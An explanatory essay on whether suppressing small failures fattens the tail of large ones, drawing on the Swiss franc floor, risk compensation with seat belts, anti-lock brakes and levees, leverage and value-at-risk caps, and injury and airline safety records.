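The first three figures in the table come from Danthine. The other two follow from the risk forecasts on Models and Risk (2015), a website by the economist Jon Danielsson.

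| Period | Annualized volatility of the euro in francs |
|---|---|
| Average from 1999 to 2011 | about 5% |
| August 2011, just before the floor | almost 30% |
| Autumn 2011, under the floor | below 10% |
| Last 500 trading days before the exit | 3.3% |
| The same window, moved on one day to include the exit | 11.5% |

A single day out of 500 more than tripled the measured volatility and accounted for over 90% of the variance. The day after the exit, the euro fell another 1.49%, about seven times a typical daily move during the floor's last two years.

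Danielsson (2015), in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, ran the risk models that banks and regulators used at the time. As the rate settled at 1.20, several models' risk estimates kept falling. One common model estimated the loss that a €1,000 position should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Its estimate was €1.93 on 6 January and €1.59 on the day of the exit, when the actual loss was about €144. Another model implied that a move of that size should happen once in 2.1 million years. Only a method designed for extreme events gave a nearly sensible answer, about once a century. After the exit, most of the models overreacted. Danielsson argues that the jump closed the gap between the pegged rate and the market's valuation, so it held almost no information about the franc's future moves.

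A longer calm record would not have helped much. A peg with a 2% chance of ending each month has a 45% chance of lasting 40 months, as long as the Swiss floor lasted. Even with a monthly risk of 7%, a peg would last that long about one time in 20. Danielsson suggests looking at the economics instead. The bank was spending more and more to hold the rate, so it was fairly likely to exit, and a large jump was inevitable once it did. At Chernobyl, too, the warning sign was how much control action it took to keep the reading steady.

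The jump does not prove that the floor made the franc riskier overall. Spread over the roughly 860 trading days of the floor, the exit alone contributes as much variance as a steady annual volatility of 8.4%. By that measure, the floor reduced volatility only if a floating franc's volatility would have exceeded 8.4%, which is well above the long-run average but far below the level in August 2011. Variance also doesn't measure harm to the economy. Jordan credited the floor with protecting it from serious damage and giving firms time to adjust, though the SNB was judging its own policy.

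### Pegs that have held

Denmark has kept the same central rate against the euro, and before that the German mark, since January 1987. Its peg came under similar pressure shortly after the Swiss exit. Lleo and Ziemba report that the Danish central bank cut interest rates four times in 18 days, to −0.75%, and bought so much foreign currency that its reserves rose to about a third of GDP. The peg held. Like the SNB, the Danish bank was holding its currency down and could print as much of it as it needed, but its commitment was older and part of a formal European arrangement.

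The Hong Kong dollar's peg to the US dollar dates from October 1983 and survived the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. From 2005 to 2019, Hong Kong's reserves grew from $122 billion to $439 billion. Neuman and colleagues note that the authorities had to defend only one edge of the band for more than a decade, but in 2018 the pressure switched to the other. Pressure on a peg sometimes reverses before anything breaks, and an overseer with enough patience then never has to pay for the gap.

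These two pegs show that not every peg ends in a crash. They don't show how common crashes are, since people cite them because they lasted. A fair estimate would need a list of all pegs, including the ones that governments abandoned quietly.

Floating currencies have heavy tails too. *Tail Behaviour of the Euro* (2011) estimated the size of the rarest daily moves in several currencies. For the Swiss franc after 1999, it estimated that a daily move expected once in four times the length of the study period would be 5.06%. Its estimates imply that doubling the size of a move makes it about ten times rarer, so a move of 15.55% would be about 45 times rarer than one of 5.06%. But the sample ended before August 2011. Danthine counts three of the euro's largest-ever daily falls against the franc in that month, when there was no floor. *Causal discovery in heavy-tailed models* (2019) also identifies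 two periods of extreme returns, August 2011 and January 2015, when the floor ended.

The franc moved far more on the day the floor ended than it ever had in a single day while floating. *On the short term stability of financial ARCH price processes* (2021) found that the move stands out even in decades of daily data on the dollar's price in francs. But between October 2007 and August 2011, with no floor, the euro lost about 40% against the franc, far more than it lost on the day of the exit. The end of the floor caused a large adjustment within minutes, but there is no good evidence that floating rates have thinner tails over longer periods. An exporter who can adapt in a year may find the slower fall easier to survive. Speed is what matters for a trader who has borrowed 20 times their own capital, because, as Lleo and Ziemba point out, they lose everything after a 5% move.

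### Threats to fine, recall or shut down

Many overseers rely on threats they rarely carry out, such as fines, product recalls or orders to shut down a plant. These threats have the same two limits as a peg, since the overseer may lack the means to carry them out or be unwilling to accept the consequences.

Suppose that a regulator can prosecute five firms a year, that the fine is $10 million, and that a firm gains $1 million by breaking a rule. If ten of 100 firms break it, each has a 50% chance of being fined, so its expected fine is $5 million. If 60 break it, the expected fine falls to about $830,000, which is less than the gain. Full compliance and widespread violation can therefore both persist, as holding and selling could in the currency example. Breaking the rule becomes profitable once more than 50 firms do it.

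A supervisor's willingness to intervene can shrink while everything seems to be going well. If a hospital comes to depend on an AI system for scheduling, it would lose more each year by switching the system off, much as the SNB's potential losses grew with its reserves. The SNB published its reserves, but few organizations track how much they would lose by carrying out their threats, so staff and suppliers may notice before the supervisor does that a shutdown has become unthinkable. Until someone tests the threat, a clean compliance record can't show whether the supervisor would carry it out.

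The comparison is limited because traders can move billions in minutes and profit by being first, whereas the first firm to break a rule usually runs the highest risk of punishment. Most firms also need months to change how they operate. A regulator's authority may therefore erode slowly, through many small violations, which gives the regulator time to respond. The damage also depends on how much the threat of intervention changes people's behavior. If they would mostly comply without it, little happens when they stop believing in it.

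A harsher threat can deter less than a milder one if people doubt that it will be carried out. A firm that sees a 90% chance of paying a $10 million fine expects to lose $9 million. If the firm sees only a 2% chance of a shutdown that would cost it $200 million, its expected loss is $4 million.

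## Do people take larger risks when small harms are prevented?

When people trust a safeguard, they may do more of a risky activity or take less care. This response, called risk compensation, can add to large failures. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, a family may build a house behind a new levee, and a bank may borrow more after several calm years.

### The arithmetic of exposure

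The total amount of severe harm is

severe harm = exposure × severe hazard.

The severe hazard is the average severe harm per unit of exposure, such as deaths per million miles driven. Total severe harm is this hazard multiplied by exposure, and minor harm is calculated the same way from its own hazard. Suppose a safeguard cuts the minor hazard by 90% and the severe hazard by 10%, and people respond by driving 30% more miles. Minor harm falls by 87% (0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13), but severe harm rises by 17% (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17), even though the average mile is safer in both respects.

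If a safeguard cuts the severe hazard by a fraction r, severe harm rises once exposure grows by more than r/(1 − r). Exposure would have to grow by more than 11% to offset a cut of 10%, more than double to offset a cut of 50%, and rise to more than ten times its old level to offset a cut of 90%. So compensation is most dangerous when a safeguard works much better against minor harm than against severe harm, because people see minor harm far more often and may judge the activity by it. If people in the example kept increasing their exposure until minor harm returned to its old level, severe harm would be nine times its old level.

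People can also compensate by taking less care, which raises the hazard itself. If carelessness raised the severe hazard per mile by 10% in the example, drivers could drive only 1% more before severe harm exceeded its old level.

Researchers usually measure compensation by how much of the expected benefit it cancels. If the severe hazard falls by 10% and exposure grows by 5%, severe harm falls by 5.5%, so compensation has cancelled 45% of the benefit. If compensation cancels the whole benefit, harm is unchanged, but the safeguard still has value because people get something from the extra exposure, such as trips they would not otherwise have made. The case against the safeguard is stronger when the extra harm falls on others.

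### Seat belts

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety rules for American cars had prevented almost no deaths overall. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices, but Peltzman's estimate, based on earlier trends, was that they would have been about the same. He found that the rules saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents.

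Later researchers mostly found much less compensation. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or none. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but maintains that critics dispute the size of the response, not the theory behind it. Peltzman also denies that the study was an argument against wearing a seat belt.

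Seat belts make serious collisions less deadly but don't prevent minor ones. If belted drivers become careless, crashes will probably become more frequent but less harmful to the people in the car, which for them is the opposite of a fatter tail. A driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so any increase in their deaths would be a sign of careless driving.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for that sign in data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. Drivers are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison can make belts appear to increase deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that resulted from new laws. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised usage by about 22 percentage points, compared with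 about 11 for laws that let police fine unbelted drivers only if they had been stopped for something else.

The table gives the estimated percentage change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by 1%.

| Comparison | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Across states | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Within each state over time | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Only changes in belt use due to laws | −0.13 | −0.04 |

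Comparing each state with itself over time reverses the sign of the first row, which on its own looks like strong compensation. The last figure for people outside cars is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a 10% rise in belt use could go with anything from a 3% fall in their deaths to a 2% rise. The data therefore rule out a large response but not a small one.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government had expected 5,536. Drivers taking more risks when belted might explain part of the gap. But cautious people are also more likely to obey a belt law, and they were already less likely to have a fatal crash.

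Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. The stricter laws were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars. Most estimates showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars. The exceptions came mainly from calculations that gave populous states more weight. In three of four such calculations, switching from the weaker to the stricter kind of law was associated with more deaths outside cars. This may reflect a real response by drivers in populous states.

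Both studies measure deaths per mile, so they can detect more careless driving but not more driving. Seat belts probably don't lead many people to take longer trips, but the same method would miss most of the response to a safeguard that mainly changed how much people did the risky activity.

Racing drivers seem to respond to safety measures much more strongly than ordinary drivers do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. On ordinary roads, riskier driving rarely cancels the full benefit of a safety measure. According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests of car safety policies have found some compensation, but they relied on aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers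 respond.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without these brakes, so that careful drivers choosing safer cars would not skew the results. They recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

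The taxi study tested the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. Cohen and Einav describe it as an extreme version of compensation, in which people have a fixed target level of risk and adjust their driving to meet it. If the theory is right, better brakes should have no lasting effect on accidents. The two groups of taxi drivers did have about the same overall crash rate, but different kinds of crashes. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes could do.

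Equal numbers of crashes can cause different amounts of harm. Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the crashes apparently caused by the brakes were less severe than those they prevented, which suggests a net reduction in harm. Wilde reports that crash severity in the trial did not differ between the groups. By either account, the trial found no increase in severe crashes.

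Evans, who worked for General Motors, also compared the 1991 and 1992 versions of seven of the company's models, which had no anti-lock brakes in 1991 but had them as standard in 1992. Evans used police reports from five states and corrected for the age of the cars and for how gradually the newer ones came onto the roads. The results are relative risks. The first, for example, compares wet roads with dry ones. The margins are one standard error.

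| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes |
|---|---|
| On a wet road | −10% (±3) |
| Involving a pedestrian | −22% (±11) |
| Involving a rollover | +39% (±16) |

Rollovers are often severe, so the last row could mean that the brakes replaced some ordinary crashes with worse ones. Evans cites another study of fatal crashes that found a higher risk for the occupants of cars with anti-lock brakes and a lower one for other road users. But risk compensation may not be the cause, because a driver whose wheels don't lock can swerve in an emergency, and may swerve off the road.

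Everyday driving also provides evidence against risk compensation. When NHTSA, the US road safety agency, observed people driving under real-world conditions, those with anti-lock brakes did not drive faster, accelerate faster or press the brake pedal harder than those without. This contradicted earlier test-track studies. Taxi drivers may have more reason to use the extra safety margin to drive faster, because they spend all day on the road and earn more by finishing trips sooner.

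### Levees

A levee fits the arithmetic at the start of this section better than a seat belt does. It stops frequent small floods completely but does little against a flood high enough to overtop it. Because the land behind it stays dry for years, people build there, and the rare flood that gets through does more damage.

The geographer Gilbert White wrote in the 1940s that flood losses are "largely acts of man". In 1958, he and his colleagues showed that building on American floodplains had continued despite two decades of federal spending on flood control. Raymond Burby (2006) called this pattern the safe development paradox in a study of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Building behind the city's hurricane levees was part of the original plan. The engineers who planned the levees in the 1960s expected most of the benefits to come from new development that the levees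 would make possible.

Later research tested the effect more directly. Meng Ding, Peirong Lin and colleagues (2023) found that building on American floodplains accelerated after levees went up, and more than it did in the surrounding counties. Along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, Ferdous and colleagues (2020) found more people living in the better protected areas. Death rates in the 2017 flood were lower where protection was weaker, perhaps because people there were better prepared. Neither study was an experiment, so other factors could explain the results. Governments tend to build levees where they expect growth, and protected areas differ from unprotected ones in other ways.

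Suppose a town has 1,000 houses on a floodplain. On average, a small flood does $10,000 of damage to each house once every ten years, and a large one does $100,000 once a century. Each kind of flood therefore costs the town an average of $1 million a year. The town then builds a levee that stops all the small floods but none of the large ones, and 30 years later there are 2,500 houses on the floodplain.

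A large flood now does $250 million of damage, compared with $100 million before the levee, and average annual damage has risen from $2 million to $2.5 million. These increases don't show that the levee did net harm, because the town might have grown without it. Suppose similar towns without levees grew to 1,800 houses over the same period. The levee then accounts for only 700 of the 1,500 new houses, and for $70 million of the extra $150 million of damage in a large flood. Without it, the 1,800 houses would have suffered an average of $3.6 million of damage a year. The levee has therefore made the large flood 39% more damaging while cutting average damage by 31%.

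By that measure, it would do net harm only if it attracted more than 1,800 additional houses. The threshold is lower if a flood that destroys a whole town does harm beyond the total damage to its houses, by closing businesses and driving people away for good.

How much more risk people take behind a levee also depends on what the town lets them build. Burby found lower insured flood losses per person in states that required local governments to plan their development. Such rules directly limit how much is exposed to flooding, which can preserve more of the levee's benefit.

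### Calm markets and borrowed money

Banks and investment funds decide how much to borrow partly based on how much prices have been moving. Suppose a fund keeps enough of its own money to absorb a price move five times the usual size. If the usual move is 2%, it needs $10 of its own for every $100 of assets. If the usual move falls to 1%, it needs only $5 and can borrow the other $95.

A 5% price fall is now enough to wipe out the fund, whereas it used to take a 10% fall. If calm has halved the size of all price moves, large and small, the fund is no more likely to fail than before, but if only everyday moves have halved, it is more likely to fail. Under the power law used earlier, moves twice as large are four times rarer, so falls of at least 5% are four times as frequent as falls of at least 10%.

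The fund also makes a price fall worse for everyone else. Suppose the fund holds $100 of assets, their price falls by 1%, and it sells some to restore its old ratio of debt to its own money. If it started with $10 of its own money, it has to sell $9 of assets, but if it started with $5, it has to sell $19. Those sales push prices down further, and other funds then have to sell too.

Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov (2014) built this feedback into a model of a whole economy in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*. They treated outside shocks to the economy separately from the risk that forced selling creates within it. Smaller outside shocks encourage borrowing, so the risk from forced selling persists in a crisis even when those shocks are very small. They called this the volatility paradox. In the model, financial contracts that spread risk more effectively can also lead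 to more borrowing and more frequent crises.

The model implies that calm prices are poor evidence of safety unless someone also checks how much people have borrowed. It doesn't imply that every calm period ends in a crisis, or that regulators should make markets more turbulent. A limit on borrowing would stop exposure from growing as markets appear calmer, much as a building rule limits development behind a levee.

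### A cap on the chance of loss

Some rules restrict how often a large loss may occur but not how large it may be. For example, many banks cap their value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed with only a given small probability. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what an investor would do if they obeyed such a cap but otherwise sought the best return.

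A simplified example with two assets shows the mechanism. An investor has $100 in cash, which earns no interest, and can buy or sell two insurance policies:

- The recession policy pays $1 in a recession, which has a 9% chance of happening this year. It costs 11 cents.
- The crash policy pays $1 in a market crash, which has a 1% chance. It costs 2 cents.

Both policies cost more than they pay out on average, so selling them is profitable most years. Crash protection has the higher markup, costing twice its average payout. Suppose the investor gets the same satisfaction from every doubling of wealth. The table shows the investor's year-end wealth under the best policy for each rule.

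| Rule | Good year (90%) | Recession (9%) | Crash (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $103.4 | $81.8 | $50.0 |
| At most a 1% chance of ending below $90 | $102.4 | $90.0 | $49.5 |
| Limit on the expected loss below $90 | $102.0 | $90.0 | $70.0 |

Without a cap, the investor sells about 22 recession policies and 53 crash policies. The cap in the second row forces the investor to sell fewer recession policies, since a recession is too likely to ignore. It doesn't require any protection against a crash, because the probability of a crash is 1%, exactly what the rule permits. The investor still sells about 53 crash policies but earns less from recession policies, and so is slightly poorer after a crash than without the cap.

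Basak and Shapiro proved that the same pattern holds for general preferences in a market where investors can trade continuously. The investor insures against moderately bad outcomes but not the worst ones, because those are the most expensive to insure. Together, the uninsured outcomes have exactly the probability that the cap permits. In their numerical cases, losses in the worst outcomes were 1 to 10% larger than without the cap.

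That increase is small, and in the example the cap also reduces the chance of ending below $90 from 10% to 1%. The cap's greater weakness is that it leaves the crash loss almost unchanged, while a different rule would have reduced it. The rule in the third row limits what it would cost to insure against losses below $90. Here the limit is 40 cents, about half what that insurance would cost under the cap. The investor then keeps $70 in a crash and gives up less than 50 cents in a good year. Basak and Shapiro found that in many realistic cases, losses in the worst outcomes were two to ten times as large under the probability cap as under this kind of limit.

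The cap can also encourage investors to take more risk after markets fall. When markets have fallen enough that the investor may miss the floor but could still reach it, Basak and Shapiro's capped investor puts more into stocks than an uncapped one would. A good result would bring the portfolio back to the floor, while a bad one would only deepen a loss that the rule already permits. In their model of a whole market, such investors make prices less volatile when the market is up and more volatile when it is down.

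Basak and Shapiro suggested that this might help explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998. Their model leaves out defaults and the other market failures that lead regulators to set such rules, so it shows the incentive but not how much damage it did. Regulators' capital requirements based on value at risk probably responded too slowly to market moves to have caused that year's turbulence.

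### Rescues and suppressed volatility

A likely government rescue also changes a bank's incentive to take risks. The owners keep the profits if a risky loan pays off, while taxpayers cover part of the loss if it doesn't. Lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to charge a risky bank higher interest. But a guarantee can also make a bank more valuable to its owners, who then have more to lose if it closes.

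Evidence from Germany suggests that the first effect is stronger. In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Dam and Koetter (2012) relied on regional politics, which affected which banks got help but not how risky they were. They estimated that a large increase in the expectation of a rescue (two standard deviations) raised a bank's probability of official distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. When German savings banks lost their government guarantees after a legal challenge in 2001, they responded by cutting off their riskiest borrowers (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014).

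An increase from 6.6% to 9.4% is substantial, but rescues can also stop one bank's failure from spreading to others, and a comparison between individual banks doesn't measure that benefit.

Nassim Taleb and Mark Blyth (2011) made a much broader claim in *The Black Swan of Cairo*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that when governments artificially suppress volatility, complex systems become fragile while showing no visible risk. They applied this to the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the Arab uprisings of 2011. They noted that Italy had remained stable through more than 60 governments since the Second World War, whereas Egypt's government had seemed secure until it fell.

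One could object that Taleb and Blyth chose the essay's cases knowing how they ended. Saudi Arabia and several other monarchies also suppressed political opposition, and their rulers survived 2011. Testing the claim would require ranking governments by how much they suppressed dissent before knowing which ones fell. In a theory where hidden risk looks just like safety, a test also needs a separate measure of risk, such as the amount of borrowing in a financial system. Otherwise, a long calm would count as evidence for the theory whether or not a crisis followed.

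Allowing small failures does not always prevent large ones, either. The United States had no federal deposit insurance before 1934, and it went through banking panics in 1873, 1893, 1907 and the early 1930s. Bank failures in those years removed weak banks, but they also frightened the depositors of sound ones.

Taleb and Blyth's argument also combines several mechanisms. A government that silences complaints may let grievances build up, as fuel does in a forest, or it may lose the information it needs to correct itself. A bank that borrows more because it expects a rescue is an example of risk compensation. These problems need different remedies, so the general advice to tolerate more volatility can help with one and make another worse.

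### When compensation is strong

People can compensate only for protection they notice or believe in. Drivers buckle a seat belt on every trip, but they may go months without braking hard enough to feel anti-lock brakes work. That could be why NHTSA saw no change in ordinary driving. How much people compensate depends more on the protection they believe they have than on what they actually have, so a safeguard they overrate is especially risky. If it cuts the severe hazard by 10% and they act as if it had cut it by half, their exposure can easily grow by more than 11%, the point at which severe harm begins to rise.

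People also need something to gain from taking larger risks. A racing driver can use a safer car to drive a faster lap, but a commuter stuck in traffic can do little to turn the protection of a seat belt into a faster trip. Floodplains are often flat and close to existing roads and jobs, which makes them attractive to build on once they seem safe from flooding. A company whose AI agents stop making small mistakes may have as much to gain by giving them more tasks.

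How much risk people take also depends on who bears the severe loss. Bearing it themselves doesn't always stop people from taking larger risks. Formula One drivers risked their own lives and still seem to have used up the extra safety. But people who pay for a large failure have a reason to stop when more exposure is no longer worth it to them. Suppose a house behind a levee is worth $2,000 a year more to its owner than one on higher ground, but has a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $300,000 of damage. The expected loss is $3,000 a year, so an owner who pays for all of it does better on higher ground. If the government covers half, the owner expects to lose only $1,500 and gains by building behind the levee. Flood insurance priced at the full $3,000 would restore the reason to stay away, but a subsidized policy for less than $2,000 would remove it again.

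## What do accident and incident records show?

The mechanisms described so far show how a safeguard against small failures could have no effect on large ones or add to them. If these mechanisms dominated in practice, workplaces and airlines with few minor incidents would have at least as many disasters as the rest, whereas safety managers have traditionally expected them to have fewer.

### Heinrich's triangle

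That expectation goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, Heinrich studied accidents at around 1,500 organizations and concluded in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety trainers draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

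Heinrich's triangle seems to offer an easy way to prevent disasters. If every accident has a 1 in 330 chance of causing a major injury, a factory that halves its accidents also halves its major injuries. It can learn how from the 329 in every 330 accidents that do less harm. Heinrich thought most accidents had the same kind of cause and blamed 88% of them on unsafe acts.

But a factory with Heinrich's ratio can prevent most of its minor events without preventing any deaths. Suppose a plant has 290 hand injuries a year, none of which could have killed anyone, and 10 gas leaks, each with a 10% chance of killing a worker. It averages one death a year, or one for every 300 minor events. New gloves prevent 200 of the hand injuries. The ratio falls to 100 to 1, but the plant still averages one death a year. Preventing half of the leaks would have halved the average number of deaths and hardly changed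 the number of minor events.

Researchers disagree about whether minor and major accidents have the same causes. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) cites one study that found that causes were consistent across levels of severity and another that found they were distinct. It also cites several studies that found a proportional ratio of minor to major accidents and one in healthcare that did not. Nobody can check Heinrich's own ratio because the original data are not available.

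### Injuries and deaths at work

Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), the study that Yorio and Moore cite for distinct causes, compared fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction. Critics of the triangle often quote its correlation of −0.82 for the years 1977 to 1991, which means that deaths were more common when other accidents were rarer. This is weaker evidence for a fatter tail than it looks, because any two rates that drift in opposite directions for 15 years will correlate strongly, even if neither affects the other.

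*The Influence of the Privatization Process on Accident Rates* reports that the non-fatal accident rate in Polish forestry fell from 12.92 in 1995 to 7.36 in 2016. The fatal accident rate averaged 0.11 while the industry was being privatized and 0.18 afterward, so fatal accidents became both more frequent and a larger share of all accidents. But the fatal rate was twice as high in the private sector as in the public sector, so moving workers into private firms could raise the average even if neither sector changed how it handled minor accidents. Small private firms may also have been less likely to report minor injuries.

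Data on individual workplaces can avoid some of these problems. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) followed 27,466 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a fatal accident there in the next. The table gives the factor by which each additional incident multiplied the chance of a fatal accident. The first column of figures is for each type of incident alone, and the second is adjusted for hours worked and the other types.

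| Additional incident in the previous year | Alone | With hours and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other injury needing more than first aid | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent effect probably comes from mine size, since a mine with ten times as many workers will tend to have more incidents of every kind. Moore and colleagues treat the two columns as rough upper and lower bounds, because adjusting for hours worked can also hide part of a real effect. In both columns, mines that had fewer of the lesser incidents did not have more fatal accidents. Severe injuries were a useful warning of fatal accidents, but minor ones added little or nothing once the mine's hours were known.

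The causes that Moore and colleagues list help explain why. Handling materials and using hand tools caused 56% of the injuries that needed more than first aid but cost no workdays. Neither is among the ten most common causes of death, and the tenth accounts for 1.3% of deaths. So a mine safety campaign that eliminated both kinds of accident would prevent more than half of these minor injuries but less than 3% of deaths. Vehicles and conveyors, which mine inspectors call powered haulage, caused 29% of deaths but only 6% of these minor injuries.

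Other industries show a similar pattern. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, former safety director Mike Taubitz said that the hazards that killed workers at General Motors in the late 1980s had nothing to do with sprains and strains. Senior managers, however, believed that nearly eliminating minor injuries would also eliminate deaths.

Many American companies measure safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analyzed 17 years of these data and found no discernible association between the rate and deaths. They also found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. A company with a true rate of 1 and a million hours worked a year would average five injuries a year,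 but chance alone will usually produce anything from one to nine. Its measured rate can therefore go from 0.2 one year to 1.8 the next without any change in safety.

Finding no association between injury rates and deaths is a weaker result than finding an inverse one. It implies that managers who focus on lowering the injury rate are not preventing many deaths, but it does not imply that they are causing any.

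Some evidence that such efforts do harm comes from British building sites, where many large contractors adopted "zero accident" policies, which treat every accident as preventable and aim for none. *UK construction safety* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017) compared four years of official accident data with the policies of major contractors. Working under a zero policy appeared to slightly increase the chance of a serious, life-changing accident or death. The paper suggests that such policies may remove opportunities to learn, but urges caution about the result. Contractors chose their own policies, and those with the most dangerous projects may have had the most reason to adopt a zero policy.

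### Incidents and deaths on American airlines

Airline records cover both minor incidents and deaths in detail, so they should be a good test of the triangle. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major US jet airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. They calculated each airline's risk of death for a passenger on a randomly chosen flight, then correlated this risk with the airline's rate of non-fatal events.

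| Type of non-fatal event | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events had somewhat lower death risks. Few airlines had the $1 billion in annual revenue needed to count as major, so these correlations can't prove that minor incidents protect against disasters, although safety writers sometimes cite them as proof. Even with ten airlines, a correlation must reach about 0.63 in size to pass the usual 5% test. A correlation of −0.34 would pass only with about 34 airlines.

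Death risk is also mostly luck over such a short period. From 1987 to 1996, the large established airlines had only 15 accidents that killed passengers in 44.7 million flights. USAir had about five times the death risk of the others, but Barnett and Wang calculated an 11% probability that chance would produce a share as large as USAir's if all the airlines were equally safe. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'.

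This much luck would hide a real link between incidents and deaths. Suppose seven equally large airlines each expect two fatal accidents a decade, and their true risks typically differ from the average by 30%. Even a perfect measure of true risk would have an expected correlation of only about 0.4 with the number of fatal accidents. A rougher measure, such as the rate of minor incidents, would do worse. Barnett and Wang use the airline comparison to argue against ranking airlines by their incidents. It is a good reason not to rank them that way, but it can't show that incidents and disasters are unrelated.

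### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack, and its vapor exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

BP then set up an independent panel, led by the former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished two kinds of safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other faults that can lead to fires and explosions.

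The panel found that BP had improved its personal injury rates and wrongly took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable. BP also collected some figures relevant to process safety but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. Similar weaknesses could have been identified from accidents at BP's plant in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded that the federal workplace safety agency had also focused on sites with high injury rates, and that this had reduced its attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents, according to CBS News. The refinery had had several fatal accidents over 30 years, but the agency had carried out only one process safety management inspection there, in 1998.

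This is an example of limited capacity, because an inspector who spends a week on hand injuries can't spend it on pressure valves. The panel described a similar problem inside BP, where the many well-meant corporate initiatives overloaded refinery staff and may have undermined process safety. Effort spent on small failures can therefore make large ones more frequent, even if the two are physically unrelated.

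It is less clear that this happened at Texas City. The panel did not investigate what caused the explosion, and it found that good injury rates gave false reassurance, not that preventing injuries took money or staff away from process safety. Cost-cutting is another possible explanation. EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* quotes Carolyn Merritt, chair of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, as saying that in 2004 BP executives had challenged their refineries to cut another 25% from the next year's budgets. The Board blamed organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP.

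### Why aviation is a counterexample

Airlines, manufacturers and regulators work hard to correct small faults, and fatal accidents have become far rarer. MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) reports Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's estimate that the worldwide risk fell about 39-fold, from one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. In Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020), Barnett said the pace of improvement had not slowed even as further gains became harder. The rate of jet losses in accidents, fatal or not, also fell by about 42% in the first decade of this century.

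Aviation's record shows that an industry can make small failures and disasters rarer together. If correcting small deviations generally made later disasters more likely, half a century of such correction should have increased the number of disasters per flight. The record doesn't rule out a small effect of this kind, since better engines, cockpit warnings and training could have outweighed it.

Barnett and Wang note that major US airlines reported twice as many incidents and accidents per flight in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, yet their passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. It is more likely that people reported more of what went wrong than that incidents make flying safer.

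One reason may be a crash near Washington in December 1974. A TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole aviation industry. NASA removes names from reports before sharing them, and the regulator generally doesn't fine a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

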